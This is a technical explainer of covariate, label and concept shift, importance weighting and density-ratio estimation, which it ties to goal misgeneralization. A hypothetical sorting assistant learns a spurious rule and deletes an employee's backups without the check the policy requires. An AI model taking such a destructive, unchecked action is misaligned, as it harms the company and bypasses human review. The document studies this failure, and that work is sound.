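# Covariate-shift corrections and their limits for goal and concept misgeneralization

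## What are covariate shift, label shift and concept shift?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is used on. Some situations may be more or less common in use than in training, or they may call for different answers. Covariate-shift corrections are statistical methods for one kind of distribution shift. They give more weight to the training or test examples that resemble the data the model will be used on, and less to the rest. "Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable. Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in 2000, in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Shimodaira had in mind sample surveys and designed experiments, where the people or conditions that researchers observe differ from the population they want to know about.

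AI safety researchers also study goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in new situations after training but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Whether a covariate-shift correction can help depends on what changes between training and use and what stays the same.

### Inputs, right answers and risk

An AI assistant might sort a company's incoming requests into those it may handle alone and those that need a human check. The request is the input, x, and the right answer, y, is either "check" or "no check". The training distribution, p_train(x,y), gives the probability of each pair of request and right answer in the data the assistant learned from. The deployment distribution, p_deploy(x,y), gives the probability of each pair when the assistant is in use.

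A loss function puts a number on each mistake. The simplest one charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of a model f is its expected loss under a stated distribution:

R(f) = E[ loss(f(x), y) ]

With the simple loss, the risk is the probability of an error, as Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) note in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. A model therefore has one risk on the training distribution and another on the deployment distribution. Nobody knows either distribution exactly, so engineers average the loss over a sample. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, show that this average equals the true risk in expectation when the sample comes from the same distribution as the risk. A sample of training data therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the training risk, but the company cares about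 the deployment risk.

Probability theory offers two ways of splitting the joint distribution into factors:

p(x,y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

The first factorization of p(x, y) multiplies how often each kind of request arrives, p(x), by the chance that such a request needs a check, p(y|x). The second multiplies how often a check is needed, p(y), by how likely each kind of request is given whether it needs a check, p(x|y). Both hold for every distribution, so neither is informative until we assume that one of its factors will stay the same when the distribution shifts.

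### One assistant under three kinds of change

In training, 90% of requests are routine and 10% are unusual. Of these, 5% of the routine requests and 60% of the unusual ones need a check, or 10.5% overall. Suppose the assistant has learned to flag every unusual request and pass every routine one. It is then wrong on 5% of routine requests and 40% of unusual ones, so its training risk is 8.5%.

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. For example, the company enters a new line of business, and unusual requests rise from 10% to 50% of the total. Unusual requests still need a check 60% of the time and routine ones 5% of the time, but 32.5% of all requests now need a check. The assistant's risk rises to 22.5%, although neither the assistant nor the right treatment of any request has changed.

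Label shift is the reverse case: p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. It goes by several names. Moreno-Torres and colleagues write "prior probability shift", and Liu and Guo (2026), in *Learning under Target Shift*, use the term in their title. Let the share of requests that need a check rise to the same 32.5%, this time because whatever makes a check necessary has become more common. Requests that need a check look as they always did (57% of them are unusual), and so do the others (about 4.5% unusual). Bayes' rule then settles the new p(y|x), and *Label Shift Estimators for Non-Ignorable Missing Data* (2023) gives the update in one line:

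p_deploy(y|x) ∝ p_train(y|x) · p_deploy(y) / p_train(y)

For an unusual request, the score for "check" is 0.60 × 0.325/0.105, or about 1.86, and the score for "no check" is 0.40 × 0.675/0.895, or about 0.30. Dividing the first score by their sum gives an 86% probability of "check", up from 60%. For a routine request, the same calculation gives about 18%, up from 5%.

Shifts of this size can change the best decision. If missing a needed check is ten times as bad as making an unneeded one, it is better to check whenever the probability that a check is needed exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. For a routine request, that probability is below the threshold in training and under covariate shift, but well above it after the label shift.

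Under concept shift, the rule p(y|x) changes. For example, a new policy might require a check on every routine request that touches customer data, so the same request now has a different right answer. If the policy raises the share of routine requests that need a check to about 29% and nothing else changes, the overall share is again 32.5%.

| | Share of requests that are unusual | Routine requests needing a check | Unusual requests needing a check | All requests needing a check | Assistant's error rate |
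|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10% | 5% | 60% | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| Covariate shift | 50% | 5% | 60% | 32.5% | 22.5% |
| Label shift | 22% | 18% | 86% | 32.5% | 17% |
| Concept shift | 10% | 29% | 60% | 32.5% | 30.5% |

A manager who knows only that 32.5% of requests now need a check cannot tell which of these shifts has happened. The request logs may not settle it either. Suppose they show that unusual requests have risen from 10% to 22%, but nobody has yet worked out the right answers for the new ones. About 17% of requests need a check if this is a covariate shift, and 32.5% do if it is a label shift. Both explanations fit the logs perfectly. Tasche (2023) calls the general problem ill-posed because many joint distributions share the same distribution of inputs, and no quantity of unlabelled inputs can separate them. Concept shift can be even harder to detect. The textbook chapter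 *Environment and Distribution Shift* in Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of all cats becoming dogs overnight and all dogs becoming cats, with the pictures unchanged, so that someone looking only at the pictures would see no shift.

The three types are best read as competing assumptions about what stays fixed, and support for any of them has to come from something other than the unlabelled inputs. The types also overlap. Label shift changes p(y|x) too, as the step from 60% to 86% shows, so it could loosely be called concept shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues avoid this overlap by requiring the other factor to stay constant. Where inputs cause answers, they define concept shift as a change in p(y|x) with p(x) constant, and where answers cause inputs, as a change in p(x|y) with p(y) constant. Ordinary usage is broader and allows both factors to change, as when a policy changes in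 the same month as the mix of requests. They list such double changes separately and, writing in 2012, considered them impossible to solve. Later work looks for intermediate assumptions. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) discusses one, sparse joint shift, which includes label shift as a special case and also covers covariate shifts confined to a few features.

### Which way the causes run

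The usual argument for choosing between covariate shift and label shift is causal. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) assumes that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect carries no information about how often each cause occurs. If inputs cause answers, p(y|x) describes the mechanism, so a change in p(x) gives no reason to expect p(y|x) to change. The paper's example is gene splicing, where the cell's basic machinery may work similarly across species with quite different genomes. If answers cause inputs, as when a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image of a 7, the mechanism is p(x|y). In that case p(y|x) depends on both the mechanism and p(y), so it changes when p(y) changes. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) concludes that we should expect p(y|x) to stay the same only when predicting effects from causes.

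Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, offer a practical test, which is to ask whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. If a dermatologist labels a skin lesion "suspicious" by looking at a photograph, editing the photograph first could change the label. It would not change a biopsy result, because the disease causes both the result and the lesion's appearance. Covariate shift is therefore the natural assumption for the dermatologist's labels and label shift for the biopsy labels, even though the images are identical and the labels may be similar.

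For the sorting assistant, the causal direction depends on what "needs a check" means. If it means that a written policy applies to the text of the request, then editing the text changes the answer, and covariate shift is plausible. If it means that the sender is attempting fraud, the fraud came first and shaped the text, so a wave of fraud will look like label shift. The direction is sometimes a matter of opinion. Moreno-Torres and colleagues class credit card fraud as a problem in which inputs cause answers, reasoning that the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, but one could equally say that the intent to steal determines the behaviour.

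The causal argument is also weaker for rules that people make than for rules of nature. The splicing machinery does not respond to a change in the genomes it processes, but a company that sees unusual requests rise from 10% to 50% may well tighten its policy. In that case, p(y|x) changes along with p(x).

The choice between covariate shift and label shift hardly matters when each input has exactly one right answer. In that case p(y|x) is always 0 or 1, and the Bayes update doesn't change it. Covariate shift then holds even when answers cause inputs, as Dive into Deep Learning points out. Label shift can change the assistant's figures of 5% and 60% because "routine" and "unusual" describe a request too crudely to determine the right answer.

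### What counts as the input, and coverage

Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift can depend on the model's task and on what its input includes. Americans in different regions call the same drink "soda" or "pop". *Dive into Deep Learning* classifies this as concept shift, while Wong's (2022) lecture notes, *Distribution shift*, give it as an example of covariate shift. Both are defensible. For a model that names the drink in a photograph, the right answer for the same photograph changes from region to region, which is concept shift. For a model that judges the mood of a text, the regional difference changes the words it receives but not the mood they express, which is covariate shift. If the first model also received the location, the rule for naming the drink from the photograph and location would be the same everywhere, and the concept shift would become covariate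 shift.

The corrections need coverage as well as a fixed rule. Coverage, also called overlap or support inclusion, means that every input possible in deployment also has a positive probability in training, so p_train(x) > 0 wherever p_deploy(x) > 0. The corrections multiply each example's loss by an importance weight, w(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_train(x), which is how many times more likely the input is in deployment than in training. If an input possible in deployment has zero probability in training, its weight would be infinite, and there would be no training example to apply it to. Castro and colleagues, writing about medical scans, say that nothing guarantees how a model will perform on kinds of variation missing from its training data.

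Describing requests in more detail makes a fixed rule more plausible but coverage less certain. If requests are described only as routine or unusual, coverage is easy, since both kinds occur in training. But "unusual" requests can differ widely. If last year's were mostly odd invoices and next year's are mostly attempts to delete backups, the 60% figure will not hold, and the fixed rule fails at that level of description. Describing each request by its full text makes a fixed rule far more believable, but almost no deployment request then has an exact match in training. Coverage becomes a claim about which texts could have appeared in training, which is hard to check.

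### The right rule and the learned rule

Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift describe differences between the training and deployment environments, and their definitions do not involve the model. Classifying misgeneralization requires distinguishing the correct rule in training, the correct rule in deployment, and the rule the model learned.

Concept shift is a difference between the correct rule in training and the correct rule in deployment. If the company changes its policy, an assistant that learned the old one perfectly starts making mistakes. An assistant can also make mistakes when the correct rule stays the same, if it learned a different rule that fit the training data. For example, the policy may always have required a check on any request that could do irreversible damage, while every such request in training happened to come from outside the company. An assistant that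 learned "check dangerous requests" and one that learned "check dangerous requests from outsiders" would then have the same training record. When a request to delete the backups comes from an employee's account, the second assistant deletes them without the check that the policy still requires.

Ordinary error is also a gap between the learned rule and the right one, but it increases training risk. The second assistant's mistake adds nothing to its training risk because the situation that would expose it never came up in training.

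*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gave the standard description of the goal-directed version of this failure, in which a system pursues an undesired goal even though the designers' specification was correct. In specification gaming, by contrast, the designers reward the wrong thing and the system exploits the flaw. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a much-cited case of goal misgeneralization, in which a game-playing agent learned to go to the end of the level when the intended goal was to collect the coin. The agent must also remain capable. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a study of agents that learn from reward, distinguishes the failure from a breakdown of capability, in which an agent can't act competently in a new setting. An assistant that efficiently deletes the backups can do more harm than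 one that freezes at the employee's request.

Goal misgeneralization can therefore happen under pure covariate shift, where the intended goal and the right action in each situation stay the same and only the frequency of situations changes. In the backup example, the training data lacks coverage of the situations that the model meets in deployment.

"Concept misgeneralization" is a convenient name for the same gap in a classifier, where the model learns a category that matches the intended one on training inputs but differs from it elsewhere. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) mentions an image model that associated insects with leafy backgrounds and so could miss an insect against other backgrounds. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026), a language model trained to classify examples of cyber harm, with a prompt that asked only about cyber harm, learned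 to flag harm in general.

"Concept misgeneralization" is not a settled term. It appears in informal discussion, by analogy with goal misgeneralization. The nearest established terms are used by the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong and his collaborators, and they cover a broader idea. In *Concept Extrapolation*, a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) use "model splintering" for the problem that features or concepts shift as the world changes. The ability they want in response is "concept extrapolation", which means carrying a concept or goal safely from the context that defined it into a more general one. In a post on the same subject, Armstrong and Gorman attribute splintering to the fact that most descriptive labels stand for bundles of correlated features and break down when the correlations do.

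Model splintering includes more than wrongly learned categories. In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong places the cases on a continuum. At one end is a car in a new colour, which is plainly still a car. At the other are changes so deep that the old categories no longer fit the world, and Armstrong says it may be really unclear what to do there. A model that fails to recognize the car in a new colour has misgeneralized, because a right answer exists. In the most extreme cases, people may not yet have decided what the right answer is, and until they do, there is no correct rule in deployment to compare the learned rule with.

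## How does importance weighting correct covariate shift, and what does it guarantee?

Importance weighting is meant for cases where the right answer for each input stays the same but the mix of inputs changes between training and deployment. Engineers multiply the loss on each labelled training example by its importance weight, w(x), and average the results to estimate the deployment risk. They can use this estimate to test a finished model, or they can train a model by minimizing it.

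### From deployment risk to training data

Written out as a sum over pairs of input and answer, the deployment risk is:

R_deploy(f) = Σ p_deploy(x,y) · loss(f(x), y)

The joint probability splits into the inputs and the rule:

R_deploy(f) = Σ p_deploy(x) · p_deploy(y|x) · loss(f(x), y)

Under covariate shift the rule is the same in training and deployment, so p_train(y|x) can replace p_deploy(y|x). Only this step uses the unchanged rule:

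R_deploy(f) = Σ p_deploy(x) · p_train(y|x) · loss(f(x), y)

Now multiply and divide by p_train(x). This step uses coverage, which rules out dividing by zero:

R_deploy(f) = Σ p_train(x) · [p_deploy(x) / p_train(x)] · p_train(y|x) · loss(f(x), y)

The fraction in brackets is w(x), and the two training factors multiply to p_train(x,y). Therefore:

R_deploy(f) = E_train[ w(x) · loss(f(x), y) ]

Kimura and Hino give essentially this derivation with integrals, and *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) states the identity for any integrable function of x and y. The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution, so we can estimate it from labelled training examples. We need deployment data only for the weights, which depend on inputs and require no labels.

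If coverage fails, the sum on the right includes only inputs that training can produce. The weighted average then omits the missing inputs' share of the risk, and this omission cannot be detected from the training sample or corrected with better weights. Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, point out that if training and deployment share no inputs, the estimate is impossible even with exact knowledge of both densities.

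Suppose the company from the earlier example now has a better assistant for sorting requests. It reads the full text and missorts 2% of routine requests and 20% of unusual ones. Unusual requests again rise from 10% to 50% of the total. If the mix of texts within each kind stays the same, every routine request has weight 0.5/0.9, or 0.556, and every unusual one has weight 0.5/0.1, or 5.

- Training error: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%
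- Weighted training error: 0.9 × 0.556 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 20% = 11%
- Deployment error: 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%

The company can therefore find out, before anyone labels a deployment request, that its error rate will nearly triple. It should use labelled examples that the assistant was not trained on, since a model's loss on its training examples is usually lower than its loss on new ones.

### What the weights cost in examples

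The identity is exact for whole distributions, but an estimate from a finite sample is noisy, and uneven weights make it noisier. The usual measure of unevenness is the second moment of the weights, E[w²]. The weights average 1 over the training distribution, so E[w²] is 1 when they are all equal and grows as they spread out. Here it is 0.9 × 0.556² + 0.1 × 5², or 2.78.

If the loss is equally noisy at every weight, weighting multiplies the variance of the average by about E[w²]. A weighted sample of n examples then gives about as precise an estimate as n / E[w²] equally weighted ones, and this number is its effective sample size. For the company, 10,000 labelled examples have an effective sample size of about 3,600. This rule of thumb doesn't account for where the errors fall. The assistant makes most of its errors on the heavily weighted unusual requests, and a direct calculation gives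 the weighted estimate a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, about the same as 2,000 labelled deployment requests would give.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, proved guarantees in terms of the same second moment. They assume that the weights are known and that the loss lies between 0 and 1. For a single model chosen in advance, and weights no larger than M, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

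R_deploy(f) ≤ R̂_w(f) + 2M · ln(1/δ) / (3n) + √( 2 · E[w²] · ln(1/δ) / n )

R̂_w(f) is the weighted average loss on the n examples. With M = 5, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the last two terms add up to 4.2 percentage points. If the company measures a weighted error of 11%, it can be 95% confident that the deployment error is below about 15.2%. With no shift, the margin would be 2.5 points.

Training is harder to cover, because the learner picks its model after seeing the data, and the weights may have no upper limit. For this case Cortes and colleagues proved a bound that holds for every model in a class at once:

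R_deploy(f) ≤ R̂_w(f) + 2^(5/4) · √E[w²] · [ (p · ln(2en/p) + ln(4/δ)) / n ]^(3/8)

Here p is the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. The margin grows with the square root of the second moment, E[w²], and shrinks as n grows, though more slowly than in the simpler bound. If E[w²] quadruples, the margin doubles, and returning it to its original size takes more than six times as many examples. If E[w²] is infinite, there is no guarantee.

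This bound is numerically very loose. Even for p = 10, the company's 10,000 examples give a margin of 68 percentage points, and for far more flexible classes the margin exceeds 100. The bound is more useful for identifying which quantities matter. The error does depend on the second moment, since the same paper gives a lower bound, for bounded weights, in which the gap between true and estimated risk grows with √((E[w²] − 1)/n).

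A finite second moment is a stricter requirement than coverage. If training and deployment inputs follow bell curves with the same centre, coverage holds because both curves are positive everywhere, but E[w²] is finite only if the training curve's standard deviation is more than about 71% of the deployment curve's. In a two-dimensional experiment with mixtures of such curves, Cortes and colleagues found that weighting worked well when this ratio was 75%, but at 30% the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 examples. Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, say that real problems often fail the second-moment condition.

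Suppose one kind of request makes up 1 in 100,000 in training and 10% in deployment, and the assistant always gets it wrong. Its weight is 10,000. A sample of 10,000 labelled requests has about a 90% chance of containing none of them, in which case the weighted estimate misses 10 percentage points of error. If one does turn up, it adds 100 points to the estimate. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many samples, but the company has only one. The true effective sample size is about 10, but an engineer who computed it from a sample without the rare kind would get nearly 10,000, because all the weights in that sample are nearly equal. Samples that miss rare, heavily weighted cases may partly explain why weighted estimates were consistently below the true error in an experiment by Kouw and Loog (2016), as reported by Kimura and Hino.

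### When a learner needs the weights

Weights can correct the estimated risk of any fixed model, but they do not always change which model is best. Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* shows that this depends on whether the model class is correctly specified, meaning that it contains the true rule. If it is, equal weights are best. Otherwise, the density ratio is the best choice of weights in the limit of large samples, and at moderate sample sizes the best weights lie somewhere between the two.

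An assistant that must give every request the same probability of needing a check learns 10.5% from the unweighted training data in the earlier example. With weighting, it learns 32.5%, which is better for deployment. This assistant has to compromise between routine and unusual requests, and the weights determine how much each kind counts. An assistant that can give each kind its own probability learns 5% for routine requests and 60% for unusual ones, with or without weights. The factor of 5 applies equally to every unusual request, so it cancels when the assistant estimates their probability of needing a check.

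Tian (2024) argues in *Lecture 3* that, under the logarithmic loss used in maximum likelihood, the true rule has the lowest expected loss at every input. It therefore has the lowest average loss over any mix of inputs, so the best model is the same for the training and deployment distributions. Weighting doesn't change which model is best, and it can make the estimate noisier.

Shimodaira proved this only for large samples, and only compared different ways of weighting the likelihood. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, removed both restrictions for a broad range of parametric models, which have a fixed number of parameters. Their result is that unweighted maximum likelihood comes within a constant factor of the best worst-case guarantee that any method can achieve, even if the density ratio is unbounded. Its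 excess risk shrinks in proportion to

Tr( I_deploy · I_train⁻¹ ) / n

where I_train and I_deploy are Fisher information matrices. I_train measures how precisely the training inputs pin down each parameter, and I_deploy how much each parameter matters for deployment predictions. The shift still does harm when deployment depends on parameters that the training data barely pin down, but weighting is not the remedy. For misspecified models, Ge and colleagues prove that weighting is optimal in some carefully constructed cases.

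Flexible models follow much the same pattern. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, studied kernel ridge regression, which can fit anything from straight lines to very flexible curves. If the true function lies outside the model class, the unweighted fit approaches the best approximation for the training inputs, and the weighted fit approaches the best one for the deployment inputs. If the true function lies inside the class (the correctly specified case), both fits approach the same function. *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) adds that a faster unweighted version then learns at the same rate as the weighted one. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) finds that linear models with more parameters than examples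 can also learn at their usual rate without weights if the shift is limited in certain directions.

The rule that a correct model needs no weights is sound for parametric models and in the large-sample limit, but not for every flexible learner with limited data. Ge and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Ma and co-authors that unweighted kernel regression can be suboptimal even when the model is correct, and that truncated weights are optimal when the density ratio has a finite second moment.

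Ge and colleagues argue that large models are expressive enough to be close to correctly specified in practice, but the University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 4* (2024), from a course on trustworthy machine learning, says that correct specification rarely holds. For misgeneralization, it matters more that Ge and colleagues also require the training data to single out one best set of parameters. The earlier rules "check dangerous requests" and "check dangerous requests from outsiders" fit the training data equally well, so the theorem does not apply, even if the assistant's model class contains the true model.

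### Flattened and capped weights

When weighting is worthwhile but too noisy, engineers can apply only part of the correction, usually by raising each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 1 applies the full correction, and λ = 0 makes all weights equal. Smaller powers pull extreme weights towards 1, which reduces the variance but leaves some bias towards the training mix.

In the company's example, λ = 0.5 turns the weights of 0.556 and 5 into 0.745 and 2.24. After rescaling so that they average 1, unusual requests count as 25% of the total:

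| λ | Unusual requests count as | Estimated error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3.8% | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 6.5% | 8,000 |
| 1 | 50% | 11% | 3,600 |

Flattening the weights halfway recovers most of the lost sample size, but it gives an error estimate of 6.5% when the true error is 11%, so it is a poor way to estimate risk. It can still be a good way to train, because the added stability may justify some bias. Zhang and colleagues show that when a linear model is misspecified, any λ below 1 may fail to produce the best model for deployment, however large the sample. If the model is correctly specified, every λ leads to the same answer as the sample grows without bound.

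The best λ depends on the size of the shift, the noise and how wrong the model is, and engineers know none of these in advance. They can choose λ by importance-weighted cross-validation, which tests each candidate on held-out examples and weights their losses. Because this test uses the full weights, it brings back some of the variance that flattening removed. Zhang and colleagues instead average models fitted with several values of λ, and their method moves towards equal weights when the model is correct.

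Capping replaces every weight above a threshold with the threshold, trading a little bias for less variance. Evidence that it helps is mixed. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that a well-chosen cap can speed up learning, and *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses truncated weights to make the same trade. But in a 2010 experiment by Cortes and colleagues, capping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of weights, and then it made the results worse. They expected caps to help less when the large weights are genuine than when they come from errors in estimating the ratio. Replacing each weight with the average of its quantile group worked better in their experiment.

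Another approach is to compute the weights on a summary of the input, as the company already does when it weights requests by kind. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) learns the summary from data. Weighting on a summary preserves the deployment risk as long as the summary keeps everything about the input that is relevant to the answer, and it averages out differences in weight between inputs with the same summary.

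Flattening and capping the weights both improve stability by giving less weight to inputs that are rare in training and common in deployment, which are also the inputs the model has been trained on least.

### Weights on answers for label shift

Under label shift, p(x|y) stays fixed and each example is weighted by its label, with w(y) = p_deploy(y) / p_train(y). The derivation is the same with x and y exchanged. These weights are hard to estimate because the company has no labels from deployment, so it cannot count how often a check is needed.

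Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, recover the weights from a classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often each prediction goes with each right answer in labelled data. If requests that need a check look the same as before, the classifier flags the same fraction of them as before. The simple assistant that flags every unusual request catches 57.1% of those that need a check and wrongly flags 4.5% of the rest. After the label shift, it flags 21.6% of all requests. If s is the share that now need a check, then

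0.216 = 0.571 · s + 0.045 · (1 − s)

which gives s = 32.5%. Dividing by the training shares gives a weight of about 3.1 for "check" and 0.75 for "no check". With more than two possible answers, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations, with the solution

w = C⁻¹ μ

Each entry of the confusion matrix C is the share of labelled examples with a given prediction and a given correct label. The vector μ lists how often the classifier makes each prediction in deployment.

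The method can find the right share even with an inaccurate classifier, as it does here with one that misses 43% of the needed checks. Lipton and colleagues require label shift, at least some training examples of every answer that occurs in deployment, and an invertible confusion matrix. With two answers, the matrix is invertible if the classifier flags one group more often than the other. The estimate becomes less reliable when the difference is small, and *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that inverting the matrix can amplify slight errors. An error of 1 percentage point in the flag rate moves s by about 2 points for the simple assistant, but it would move s by 20 points for a classifier that flagged 50% of one group and 45% of the other. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) reviews alternatives, including one that penalizes weights far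 from 1 and one based on maximum likelihood.

Two answers are much easier to cover than all possible texts, but the label-shift assumption that p(x|y) is fixed already rules out new kinds of input. If attempts to delete backups arrive for the first time, the distribution of requests that need a check changes, and the assumption is false. The method cannot detect this by itself, and it would return the same result if a covariate shift had caused the rise in flags.

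### Conditions for the covariate-shift guarantee

1. The rule p(y|x) is the same in training and deployment. If it changes, the weighted average estimates the risk of new inputs under the old rule.
2. Coverage holds.
3. Engineers can estimate the weights, and the weights have finite variance. Estimating a density ratio for long texts is a hard problem in its own right, and E[w²] must also be small compared with the number of examples.
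4. The learner's solution responds to the weights. This matters for training but not for testing a finished model, and some large neural networks end up with nearly the same solution whatever the weights.
5. The loss scores what the designers intended. The identity holds for any loss, including one that charges nothing for the mistake they most want to avoid.

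## Can the density ratio be estimated for the inputs of a modern model?

The company in the earlier examples could find its weights by counting because it sorted requests into only two kinds. Counting fails for full texts because almost no text occurs twice, so engineers must estimate the density ratio from two samples of unlabelled inputs, one from training and one from deployment. Good methods exist for doing this when the inputs have few dimensions and the two distributions are close. For long texts and agent runs, in which a model repeatedly acts and reads the result, the estimates become unreliable, and even exact weights can vary too much to be useful.

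### Why engineers estimate the ratio directly

The obvious method is to estimate p_deploy(x) and p_train(x) separately and divide the first by the second, but division magnifies errors wherever the training density is small. Suppose the true densities at some input are 0.010 in deployment and 0.002 in training, so the weight is 5. If the estimate of the training density is too low by 0.001, the weight doubles to 10. The same error at an input with a training density of 0.1 would change the weight by only 1%.

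The separate densities can also be harder to learn than their ratio. If training and deployment have the same distribution, the ratio is 1 everywhere, however irregular that distribution is. In *Local polynomial density ratio estimation*, Holzmann and Meister (2026) prove this by adding to a density a tiny spike with a matching dip beside it, so narrow that samples of a given size cannot reveal it. No method can therefore guarantee an accurate estimate of the density at that point, but their estimator still recovers the ratio. Request texts have many such irregularities, including templates, signatures and stock phrases, and those that are equally common in training and deployment cancel out of the ratio.

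Direct estimation does not remove the problem of high dimension. In Holzmann and Meister's analysis, the squared error shrinks in proportion to

n^(−2β / (2β + d))

where n is the size of the smaller sample, d is the number of dimensions and β measures how smooth the ratio is. No method has a better worst-case rate for ratios of that smoothness. With β = 2, halving the squared error takes about 2.4 times as much data in one dimension, 11 times as much in ten dimensions and 67 million times as much in a hundred. Language models represent texts with vectors of thousands of numbers. The worst case may be too pessimistic, because the real ratio might depend on only a few features. *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) pursues this possibility by building the ratio out of low-dimensional projections of the data.

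### Four estimators

Kernel mean matching chooses a weight for each training input so that the weighted training sample has the same average features as the deployment sample:

minimize ‖ (1/n) Σ w_i φ(x_i) − (1/m) Σ φ(x′_j) ‖²

Here the x_i are n training inputs, the x′_j are m deployment inputs, and φ(x) is a list of features defined by a similarity function called a kernel. If one feature records whether a request mentions an invoice, such requests must be about as common in the weighted training sample as in the deployment sample.

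KLIEP, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, fits a function r(x) that takes high values on deployment inputs. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) gives its objective:

maximize (1/m) Σ log r(x′_j), subject to (1/n) Σ r(x_i) = 1 and r ≥ 0

The constraint makes the weights average 1 over the training sample, as true importance weights do. Without it, making r larger everywhere would improve the score.

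Least-squares importance fitting, or LSIF, looks for the function with the smallest squared distance from the true ratio w(x). The true ratio is unknown, but expanding the square removes it from the part that matters:

E_train[ (r(x) − w(x))² ] = E_train[ r(x)² ] − 2 · E_deploy[ r(x) ] + constant

The middle term follows from the importance-weighting identity. Engineers can estimate both remaining averages from their samples.

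The fourth method trains a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. If η(x) is the classifier's probability that x came from deployment, Bayes' rule gives

w(x) = (n / m) · η(x) / (1 − η(x))

Suppose the company has 10,000 training requests and 2,000 deployment requests. Each sample contains 1,000 unusual requests, so for these η = 0.5, the odds are 1 and the weight is 5. The other 9,000 training requests and 1,000 deployment requests are routine, so for these η = 0.1, the odds are 1/9 and the weight is 0.556. These weights match those in the earlier example. Omitting the factor n/m = 5 would make every weight, and therefore the estimated error rate, five times too small.

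With one free value for "routine" and one for "unusual", all four methods give the same two weights here. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting to Continuous Covariate Shift via Online Density Ratio Estimation*, explain the family resemblance. Each method minimizes the average Bregman divergence between the true ratio a and the estimate b:

B(a, b) = ψ(a) − ψ(b) − ψ′(b) · (a − b)

The choice of ψ determines how heavily each kind of error counts. Setting ψ(t) = (t − 1)²/2 gives LSIF and kernel mean matching, ψ(t) = t log t − t gives KLIEP, and ψ(t) = t log t − (t + 1) log(t + 1) gives a logistic classifier. Their estimates differ when samples are small or the fitted function is too simple. None of these methods uses labels, so none can detect a change in the rule relating inputs to labels. Detecting such a change would require weighting inputs and labels jointly, using labelled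 deployment examples.

Classifiers are the usual way to estimate the ratio for large models, partly because engineers can start from a pretrained network. Some pretrained networks already contain a form of density ratio. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) points out that models trained to match images with captions learn how much more likely an image is given a particular text than it is overall. Engineers can therefore compute the weights from a short description of the deployment setting. In the paper's tests, one extra prompt raised F1, a measure of classification accuracy, by up to 7 points. The method works only if someone can describe the deployment inputs in words.

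### When the two samples are easy to tell apart

Weighting works poorly when a classifier can separate training from deployment inputs almost perfectly. The classifier then gives most training inputs a probability close to 0 of coming from deployment, so their weights are also close to 0, while the few it mistakes for deployment inputs get very large weights. Those large weights are also very sensitive to small errors in the probability. With equal numbers of training and deployment samples, a probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99, and 0.999 gives 999. *KMM-CP* (2026) warns that classifier-based weights depend on well-calibrated probabilities and can have high variance where the distributions barely overlap.

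Two bell curves show how quickly this happens. If both have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are δ apart, the exact weight is w(x) = exp(δx − δ²/2), with x measured from the training centre, and E[w²] = exp(δ²).

| Distance between centres | Accuracy of the best classifier | Median weight of a training example | E[w²] | Effective size of 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.61 | 2.7 | 3,700 |
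| 2 | 84% | 0.14 | 55 | 180 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.011 | 8,100 | about 1 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.0003 | 8.9 million | less than 1 |

Coverage holds in every row, and the weights are exact. In practice the weights must be estimated, and the estimate can also fail. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, named this failure the "density chasm". They measured the gap between the distributions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log w(x) over deployment inputs, in nats. Classifier-based estimates usually worked well when the divergence was below about 20 nats but were often severely inaccurate above that.

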